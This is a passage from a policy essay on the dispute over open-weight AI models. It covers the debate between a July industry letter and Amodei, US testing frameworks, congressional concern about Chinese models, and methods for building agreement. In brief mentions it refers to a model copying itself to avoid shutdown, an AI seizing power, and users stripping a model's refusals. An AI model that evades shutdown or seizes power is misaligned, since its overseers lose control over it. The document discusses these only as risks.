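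The exemption was in doubt from the beginning. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. As of early December, no public account had established whether the framework's final terms cover open models.

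The framework would do little about Chinese models in either form, because it depends on developers volunteering. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the public-affairs firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### The letter and the reply, claim by claim

The letter and Amodei's reply agree on more than the public argument suggested.

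| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No, and barring American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals |
| Can a developer control released weights? | No, and altered copies are difficult to trace or reverse | No, and safeguards and monitoring are very difficult to apply |
| Do open weights benefit the economy? | Yes, through wider access, more competition and greater control for customers | Yes, although they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" |
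| What should the law do about distillation? | Target unlawful extraction without sweeping limits on the technique | Use targeted rules, and crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Does openness favour defenders? | Yes, because it spreads defensive tools and lets many teams find flaws | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| Does openness make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine and improve the models | Not necessarily |
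| Should testing before release be mandatory? | No position, though they favour rigorous evaluation | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Should American companies sell powerful chips to China? | No position | No |

The agreement on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is partly just in the wording. The signatories worry that a law against theft would also cover a common way of improving and testing models. Amodei worries that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their supply of chips would normally allow. Both could accept a narrow rule against using fake accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk. They would be more likely to disagree about a company that paid for access and trained a competing model on the answers.

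The two sides mostly have different dangers in mind when they discuss defence. The signatories discuss cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. They add that a few closed models would become single points of failure, which attackers could breach or which could fail in ways outsiders can't see. Amodei discusses biology, where he fears that models will help people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. He says defence takes years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as evidence. The signatories' letter doesn't address this danger, but Amodei's example doesn't refute their argument about software. A policy could reasonably treat the two fields differently.

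The most important practical disagreement is over mandatory testing. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is ambiguous. If a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, they could accept limits on a model that builds working attacks in a test. If somebody has to suffer the harm first, any protection will come after the weights are public. The ambiguity probably made the letter easier for such a large group to sign.

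Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails testing. The developer of a closed model could add filters and take the test again. Users can strip an open model's safeguards, so its developer's only safe option may be to keep the weights private. A testing rule worded identically for open and closed models could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open ones. Amodei answers that testing should establish whether an open model poses an extra risk and whether its developer can reduce it, for example by training the model in modules and removing the dangerous ones. That answer depends on such methods working in large models, which nobody has yet shown.

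### Is mandatory testing close to a consensus?

Amodei wrote that mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, is "actually close to a consensus". He cited the Trump administration's recent moves toward such testing and industry proposals to test the most capable models regardless of their origin or openness. Those proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

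The administration's record gives Amodei limited support. Trump's June order made testing voluntary and explicitly did not authorise anything stronger. A week after his statement, the administration presented a framework that excluded open models. Even if it later added them, the testing would be voluntary. The order also requires no tests for biological risks or for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), both of which Amodei wants tested.

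The July letter doesn't endorse mandatory testing either, but five of its signatories went further in September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed through its xAI business, joined Anthropic and Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms. Each company will monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The signatories also acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

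The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and the quoted terms make no exception for open ones. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to bind the wider industry. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without deciding whether its weights are safe to publish. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 4 December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

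The closest proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. His statement supports part of Amodei's claim, but a law could require all three without requiring a test before each release.

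Supporters of a federal law may also have other motives. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress extended it. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalised. A company might support this package mainly to replace several sets of rules with one. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November.

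Some officials distrust the companies that ask for rules. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to obtain regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". Exempting less capable models from such rules would protect most start-ups, but not a small company with a very capable model.

Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks, but he cites no Chinese endorsement. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that leading American developers broadly accept that outsiders should check their safety work. Neither they nor the government have agreed that every capable open model must pass a test before release.

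### Safety advocates who stayed neutral

Some supporters of open weights suspected that the AI safety movement was behind the proposed restrictions. Scott Alexander, a writer in that movement, disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He reports that most safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its campaigning, though he says he may have missed some. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they presented this as a side effect.

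Alexander is neutral too, although he doubts that open weights can last. One reason is that he expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn about a new danger and prepare for it. The other is that he believes governments seldom make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their influence for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late, such as an AI system seizing power, rather than spend it on criminal hacking. If criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to ban the models.

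He finds biological attacks harder to dismiss. He notes that among the attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median death toll was zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably prompt governments to act before a very large one happened. He acknowledges that a small attack might not come first, because these attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast.

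Another weakness of this strategy is that a ban after an attack would stop new releases but leave every published model in circulation. That might be tolerable if models improve in small steps, since available models would be only slightly more dangerous than the one used in the attack, but after a large jump in ability, the ban could come too late.

Alexander is also sceptical of how Amodei presents Anthropic's position. The company supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. On his reading, a company could oppose a general ban on open weights and still want to stop the release of the best open models.

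A trade might appeal to both sides. For example, the government could give AI companies relief from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, in return for releasing models openly on a schedule. The schedule could give defenders a known period to prepare and give supporters of openness a date when they would get the weights. But nobody can know in advance how dangerous a model will be on that date, so the trade would need an exception for models that fail a test, and the parties would have to agree on the test. The antitrust relief would also have to be narrow, or companies might use it to coordinate prices.

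### The case against Chinese models

Congress was more concerned with where the models came from. Two House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and published their report on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

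*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the committees' evidence. American models could cost companies up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when used through a programming interface, although the committees didn't calculate the cost of running an open model privately. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Actual use of open-weight models may be higher, because OpenRouter can't count models that companies run themselves.

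The committees also studied particular companies. Airbnb used models from Alibaba in customer support and praised their flexibility. Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

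The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee, both Republicans, compare these models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to find than the equipment was, because companies can adapt and rename them. They also fear that American users will come to depend on China, which has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But an American company that has already downloaded a model could keep running it after such a restriction, and would lose access only to newer versions. It would therefore be less dependent than a company relying on a service that a foreign company can switch off.

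The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are correct, the breaches are better evidence of real danger than a simulated attack, although they don't show that the attacker would have failed with a closed model. But they aren't a good argument for restricting American users, since attackers can use a model against banks that have never installed it.

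Most of the committees' proposed restrictions nevertheless apply to users. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them. These rules could protect such systems if the models have hidden flaws. Uren finds the committees' evidence of such flaws vague, since any AI system might have problems that ordinary tests miss. He notes that DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, already treats their outputs as untrusted and checks the files it downloads.

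Uren strongly supports another recommendation, a national programme to create American open-weight models. According to Mint, it would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. That access could amount to authorised distillation, so it would need the cooperation of the companies whose models the programme used. The recommendation also puts the committees closer to the signatories of the July letter than one might expect from their warnings about Chinese models.

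The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September, follows the same approach. It would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries. Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, presented it partly as a response to national security and economic risks. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls this approach a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese products, but a model's origin is a poor guide to how much it could help a criminal. Amodei also writes that, for misuse, it doesn't matter whether an open model comes from China or elsewhere.

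### Facts, interests and values

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements with better evidence. They can measure whether access to a model helps attackers or defenders more in a particular field, and how quickly defenders make use of a head start. Establishing how much Chinese progress depends on American technology is harder. Amodei claims that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and the House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. If they are right, stricter controls would give defenders more time before an open model catches up, but they would help little if Chinese developers can make similar progress without American chips or the outputs of American models.

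Commercial interests make the claims harder to judge, because nearly every party would profit from the policy it recommends.

| Party | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | More customers for its chips if many organisations run their own models, and more sales if exports stay legal |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Revenue from renting computers to people who run open models |
| OpenAI and Google | Freedom to publish open models alongside the closed ones they sell |
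| DoorDash | Continued use of the cheap Chinese models it already relies on |
| Mozilla | Less dependence on a few large AI companies |
| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competition, and testing rules that a large closed developer can meet more easily than most open ones |

A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and some companies took positions that went against theirs. OpenAI and Google signed a letter that favours competitors of their paid services, and Anthropic opposed a ban that would have protected it from cheap Chinese models. Both sides' forecasts still deserve independent checks, especially when a company is judging its competitor's model.

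Evidence alone can't determine how much danger people should accept in return for independence from large AI companies. Alexander compares someone who owns an AI model to a free farmer, and someone who can only rent one to a serf. A person who shares this view may be willing to accept the damage from some additional cyberattacks, but someone who runs a hospital network may not.

The parties also differ on what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Amodei would make Tarn test its model before publishing the weights, because nobody can undo the release. The letter's signatories worry more about a premature restriction, which could drive developers abroad and leave a few companies in control of the technology.

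## How can a meeting of opponents find agreement?

Dario Amodei and the signatories of the July letter argued through public statements and never had to answer each other's questions. If an organiser brought people like them together for a few days to discuss whether the invented company Tarn should publish its flaw-finding model, the meeting could produce three kinds of result. Some participants might change their minds. Others might keep their views but support the same measure for different reasons. For example, both camps might want the model tested, one to prove it dangerous and the other to prove it safe. Participants who can't agree on any measure might still work out what divides them. They might find that they agree about how well the model hacks but disagree about how quickly hospitals repair their software.

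### Two months of argument about AI risk

A 2023 experiment suggests that organisers shouldn't count on changing minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In this method, opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's views.

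The eleven sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters, generalists who are unusually skilled at prediction. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks the participants made forecasts and debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most. Most cruxes were about events before 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

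| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

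Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first item on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

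The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Much of the remaining disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought of AI as a more intelligent species, and noted that many large mammals had died out after humans arrived.

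The study was small and had no comparison group, and the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly. A meeting on open models might do better, because participants could answer some of its questions within months, such as whether criminals have used a particular model. Finding out whether AI will cause an extinction would take much longer. But they would probably still disagree, as the study's participants did, about how far to trust a theoretical argument before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

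More encouragingly for organisers, one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. This suggests that people with very different forecasts can support the same measure.

Opponents can also write down predictions and check them later. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests, while experts had given 21.4%,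 25% and 43.5%. A meeting on open models could record similar predictions, such as how many months it will take an open model to match a particular closed one.

Scientists often use the term "adversarial collaboration" more narrowly. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as opposing scientists designing decisive tests together. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) used two studies with 6,181 participants to test three rival hypotheses about how political ideology affects people's willingness to update their beliefs in response to evidence. Opponents in the dispute over open weights could design a biology trial the same way, agreeing beforehand on the comparison groups and on what result would count against each side. This would make it harder for the losing side to dismiss the result.

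### An experiment with a mediator

Groups can move closer together when a mediator helps them write a joint statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this on political questions with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Their mediator was an AI system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with groups of about five people:

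1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the best drafts by simulating a ranked-choice election.
3. The members ranked the drafts they received and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system wrote new drafts that took account of the criticisms, and the members ranked those too.

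The researchers first compared the machine with human mediators, using 439 participants in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group received some training and wrote a rival statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The comparison provides little evidence about professional facilitators, because the human mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their drafts.

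For a convening, the more important question is whether people's opinions moved. In the main experiments, with 1,692 participants, groups converged, and the gap between the percentages for and against a position grew by about eight points on average. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not converge. Groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's also tended to converge, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

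Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put in more work by then, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new drafts did not use them. Participants ranked the drafts that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

Revision also gave more weight to people in the minority, who made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still shifted more often towards the majority, whose share grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority's grew in 20–26%.

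Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that groups across the sample had moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. A meeting on open models may be more like the Brexit discussion than the prison one, because many participants have already taken a public position and work for organisations with a stake in the result.

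A system that seeks the widest endorsement has a weakness, since people can easily endorse a vague statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the critic Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That defence is reasonable, but it means the organisers of a convening can't tell from a high endorsement score whether people support a measure or merely accept a summary as accurate, so they would have to ask them.

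Pol.is software maps a disagreement by having participants vote on one another's statements and grouping people who vote alike. *Habermolt*, a 2026 paper on AI representatives in deliberation, contrasts this approach with the Habermas Machine. The paper also points out that AI mediators don't save participants much work, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

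Using an AI system to write the draft would be awkward at a meeting about AI policy. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Participants might also distrust a draft by a Google model, since Google signed the July letter. But organisers can follow the same procedure without AI. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. A human drafter could write several versions and let participants rank them.

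### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) gave that name to cases where people in a legal dispute can agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on a fundamental principle. For instance, two judges might both rule that the police needed a warrant to search a phone, one mainly to protect privacy and the other to limit the power of the state, without settling which matters more. If people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein sees this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect.

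People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, counts this as a second kind of incompletely theorized agreement. People drafting a constitution can agree on "freedom of speech" while expecting different things from it. At a convening, "developers should release models responsibly" would be such an agreement. "Developers should test a model with its refusals removed before publishing the weights" is specific enough that somebody could check whether Tarn had followed it.

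The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, summarise it as people with apparently inconsistent moral doctrines converging on particular principles of justice, which then support a shared political community. A Catholic and an atheist might both endorse freedom of conscience, each for reasons that come from their own beliefs. Rawls expected such a consensus to survive a shift in power, because each person would have moral reasons to keep to it. Sunstein's judges, by contrast, may agree only on the ruling, and nothing commits them to agreeing on the next case. A convening that lasts a few days is much more likely to reach Sunstein's kind of agreement than Rawls's.

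In 2021, Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They were concerned about a division between people working on present problems, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more powerful AI in the future. They argued that the two groups would influence policy more if they cooperated on selected measures, even if they never settled which problems mattered most. They thought such agreements suit cases where people urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem but can't resolve their underlying disagreement soon.

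One of their examples applies directly to open models. Both groups might support norms that make researchers more careful about publishing work that others could misuse. Some would be worried about criminals or disinformation, and others about the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open. Stix and Maas also suggest joint work on military AI and on protecting public debate from AI-enabled disinformation.

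Historical examples suggest that experts have more influence on policy when they unite. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists. This helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, disagreed publicly in the early 2000s and arguably lost a chance to engage politicians in developing the technology responsibly. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the better results, but they make that explanation plausible.

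Critics can object that an agreement like this will break when the parties have to settle the details, and Stix and Maas largely accept the point. Because the parties never examined their deeper disagreement, they may not know which future question will split them. An early agreement on one policy could also cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer a better one. Worst of all, the parties might agree only on a vague principle, which hides their disagreement and gives nobody anything to do. Stix and Maas reply that parties should tie the agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests rather than a statement that developers ought to be responsible.

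The reply is right about what makes an agreement useful, but it doesn't make agreement easier. The parties have to argue about the details before they sign instead of afterwards, and some will then refuse to sign. Sunstein's judges have an easier task because they only need to decide the case in front of them, while a general rule has to cover many future cases. Participants who can't agree on a general rule for open release could discuss particular models, as the judges do with cases. They might all agree that a certain model should have stayed private, even if they can't agree where to draw the line.

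### How organisers prepare and run a meeting

An agreement can only reflect the views of the people invited, so the guest list should include people from both sides. An organiser who wanted to discuss Tarn's model might invite an open developer, a closed developer, a company that hosts models, someone responsible for a hospital's computers, a biosecurity specialist and an official. They would also have to be able to talk to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for people who held strong views but were collaborative, and its moderators stepped in a few times when the online debate became combative. Choosing collaborative people makes a meeting more productive, but they may be more agreeable than the people they are supposed to represent. The organiser should therefore ask whether each participant speaks for an employer or only for themselves.

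Before the meeting, everyone receives the same background paper. It defines terms, sets out the undisputed facts, and gives each side's best evidence on the rest. Without it, participants could spend the first morning discovering that only some of them use "open source" for any downloadable model. In the forecasting project, only the sceptics were asked to read essays making the case for AI risk. That made sense because critics of the earlier tournament suspected that its superforecasters had never encountered the main arguments. At a policy meeting, though, a one-sided reading list would give the side assigned the reading a reason to distrust the organiser. Each camp could instead choose a few texts for the other to read.

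Participants also need to know who will hear what they say. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An employee could then admit that their company's tests are weak, or that it could accept a delay, without being quoted by name in a newspaper. Rosenberg and colleagues gave their participants aliases for the same reason. But outsiders then can't tell who made a concession, or whether anyone important did. Organisers should also decide early whether the final document will list the participants, and whether being listed means endorsing the text.

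During the discussion, a facilitator tries to separate people's positions (what they demand) from their interests (why they demand it). Suppose Tarn insists on publishing its weights next month, and a hospital network insists that it never publish them. Tarn may mainly want developers to adopt its model before a rival's, and the hospitals may mainly want time to repair their software. Delaying the release to a fixed date and giving software makers early access would partly serve both interests. This won't work for every conflict. If someone believes that a model could help a terrorist start a pandemic, their interest and their position may be the same.

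For questions with a numerical answer, organisers can use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each participant privately writes an estimate and the reasons for it. The organiser circulates the answers without names, and everyone answers again, usually for two or three rounds in all. Because the answers are anonymous, people can change their minds without embarrassment, and a senior participant has less influence over the rest. Estimates may also converge because people get tired or don't want to stand out, so the organiser should publish the final range and the reasons people gave, rather than just an average.

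When the group is ready to write something, one drafter prepares a single text, collects everyone's objections and redrafts it until further changes stop helping. If each side brought its own draft, the participants would defend their own wording. The British experiment supports this method, since people preferred statements that had been revised in response to their criticisms. But the method gives the drafter a lot of influence, particularly over which objections count as minor. Two drafters from opposing camps could share the work.

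The final document should list the open questions beside the agreed points, as the Carnegie Endowment did after its 2024 meeting at Bellagio. Otherwise readers may assume the participants agreed on everything the document leaves out. Identifying the type of each question also helps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the premises of those arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Participants at a meeting on open models might disagree about what "open" means, how far open models trail closed ones, whether access to a model causes more attacks, and how much danger is acceptable. They can settle the definition by agreeing on wording, and research can help with the facts and causes.

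### Five parties and one threshold

Suppose five parties discuss Tarn's model, and all accept that developers should test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights. They choose a test with 100 tasks and agree that testers should remove the model's refusals first. Under the proposed rule, a developer must keep the weights private if the model's score reaches a certain threshold. Each party privately writes down the range of thresholds it could accept. Tarn's model scores 40.

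| Party | Acceptable thresholds | Decision on Tarn's model |
|---|---|---|
| Government security agency | 10–25 | Keep private |
| Safety non-profit | 20–35 | Keep private |
| University laboratory | 30–50 | Depends on the threshold |
| Open-model developer | 45–70 | Publish |
| Hosting platform | 60–80 | Publish |

No threshold is acceptable to all five parties, because the highest minimum in the table (the platform's 60) is greater than the lowest maximum (the agency's 25). In fact, at most two of them could accept any given threshold.

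The organisers could defend each word of an announcement that the participants "agreed on a threshold-based approach to open release", but most readers would think that the parties were close to a rule. Announcing an average would be worse, because the midpoints of the five ranges average 42.5, which only the university laboratory could accept.

The meeting can still truthfully report quite a lot:

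- All five parties want developers to test a model's hacking ability, with its refusals removed, before publishing the weights.
- On this test, all five would let a developer publish a model that scores below 10, and all five would keep a model private if it scores 80 or more.
- They did not agree on a threshold between those scores. The report should print the five ranges, with names if the parties consent.
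- Part of the gap comes from a factual disagreement. Suppose the agency thinks that most hospitals take a year to install a repair, and the platform thinks they take a month. The report can name a study that would find out.
- Part of it comes from values, because the open developer would accept more cyberattacks than the agency would to keep AI out of the control of a few companies.

The facilitator could also try changing the rule. Suppose the developer of a model that reaches the threshold no longer has to keep it private, but must give software makers six months to use it for repairs before publishing the weights. The agency and the non-profit keep their ranges. A delay burdens the other three parties much less than a ban, so each now accepts any threshold from 20 up to its old maximum. All five ranges then include 20 to 25, and the parties can agree on a delay.

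Under this rule Tarn would have to wait six months, because its model scored 40. After that, the agency would still want the weights kept private, and the platform would still want them published. The report would have to record that the parties had agreed on the delay but not on what should happen when it ends.

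## What did the Carnegie meeting at Bellagio agree on?

In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, invited experts with widely differing views on open models to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. After several days of structured discussion, the participants signed a joint paper. They agreed that open and closed models both have legitimate uses, and that some models may need a slower or more restricted release. They did not agree on which models those are, and listed seventeen unanswered questions.

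### The participants and their paper

*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) was published in July. Its eighteen authors included people from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Elizabeth Seger had led the study that argued for keeping some future models closed, and Deborah Raji was a fellow at Mozilla, which had published the reply. Deep Ganguli worked for Anthropic and Nicklas Lundblad for Google DeepMind. Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI came from organisations that publish or host open models. Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, also signed. Most of the others worked at universities, the research organisation RAND or Carnegie.

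Carnegie and RAND had already hosted a meeting on foundation models on 10–12 November 2023, according to RAND's *Foundation Model Convening* (2024). None of the eighteen authors at Bellagio worked for a Chinese AI company. That gap mattered less in 2024 than it would now, when Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.

Bateman and colleagues state that they speak only for themselves and that their points do not commit them or their organisations to act, so Zvyagina's signature did not oblige Meta to do anything. This probably made signing easier, since people could accept points that their employers would have refused to commit to. It also means that a company cannot break the agreement, and its later conduct can only show whether it does what some of its staff thought reasonable.

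### The seven points

The paper presents seven points of "emerging consensus". Most of them give something to each side and leave the hardest part open.

| Point | For supporters of openness | For supporters of restriction | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The picture of two rigid camps is out of date | Open models have a lasting and positive role | A few models may be too risky for an immediate open release | Which models, and who draws the line |
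| 2. Openness is a range of choices that serve several goals | Transparency, access and wider participation are worthwhile | Publishing weights is not always necessary or sufficient to achieve them | Which goals come first when they conflict |
| 3. Publishing weights tends to increase both the benefits and the harms of a model | Anyone with the skill and resources can adapt and study the model | The harm may be irreversible and very hard to monitor | Whether the benefits or the harms grow more |
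| 4. Developers should weigh marginal risks and marginal benefits | A release is risky only so far as it adds to existing dangers, and its benefits count too | More capable models need stricter testing and monitoring | The baseline for the comparison |
| 5. No compelling evidence shows that a major company has released an open model it clearly should not have | The record so far contains no clear mistake | The judgement is tentative, because methods of assessing harm are immature | How much evidence would make a mistake clear |
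| 6. Release decisions are value judgements, and decision-makers must explain them | People may differ in how much risk they accept | Profit and self-interest are not good enough reasons | Who decides, and with what authority |
| 7. Open models are not the same as open-source software | The two share tools and many values | Nobody can analyse a model as fully as ordinary code | What should count as open-source AI |

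### Have the two camps converged?

The participants agreed that the main policy question had shifted from whether developers should release models openly to where to draw the line in specific cases. They found that public access to the vast majority of models up to 2024 had caused no known harm that outweighed its apparent benefits. They expected open and closed models to continue to coexist. They also accepted that a small number of current models, and an unknown number of future ones, might have abilities that available safeguards could not contain.

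Neither camp had to give up much to sign this. Seger's 2023 study had already acknowledged that open release had so far done more good than harm, and the signatories of Mozilla's joint statement had admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release models. Bellagio made progress by getting people from both camps to sign the same text. Those who favoured restriction accepted open models as a permanent part of the industry, and those who favoured openness accepted that a developer should sometimes wait before releasing a model.

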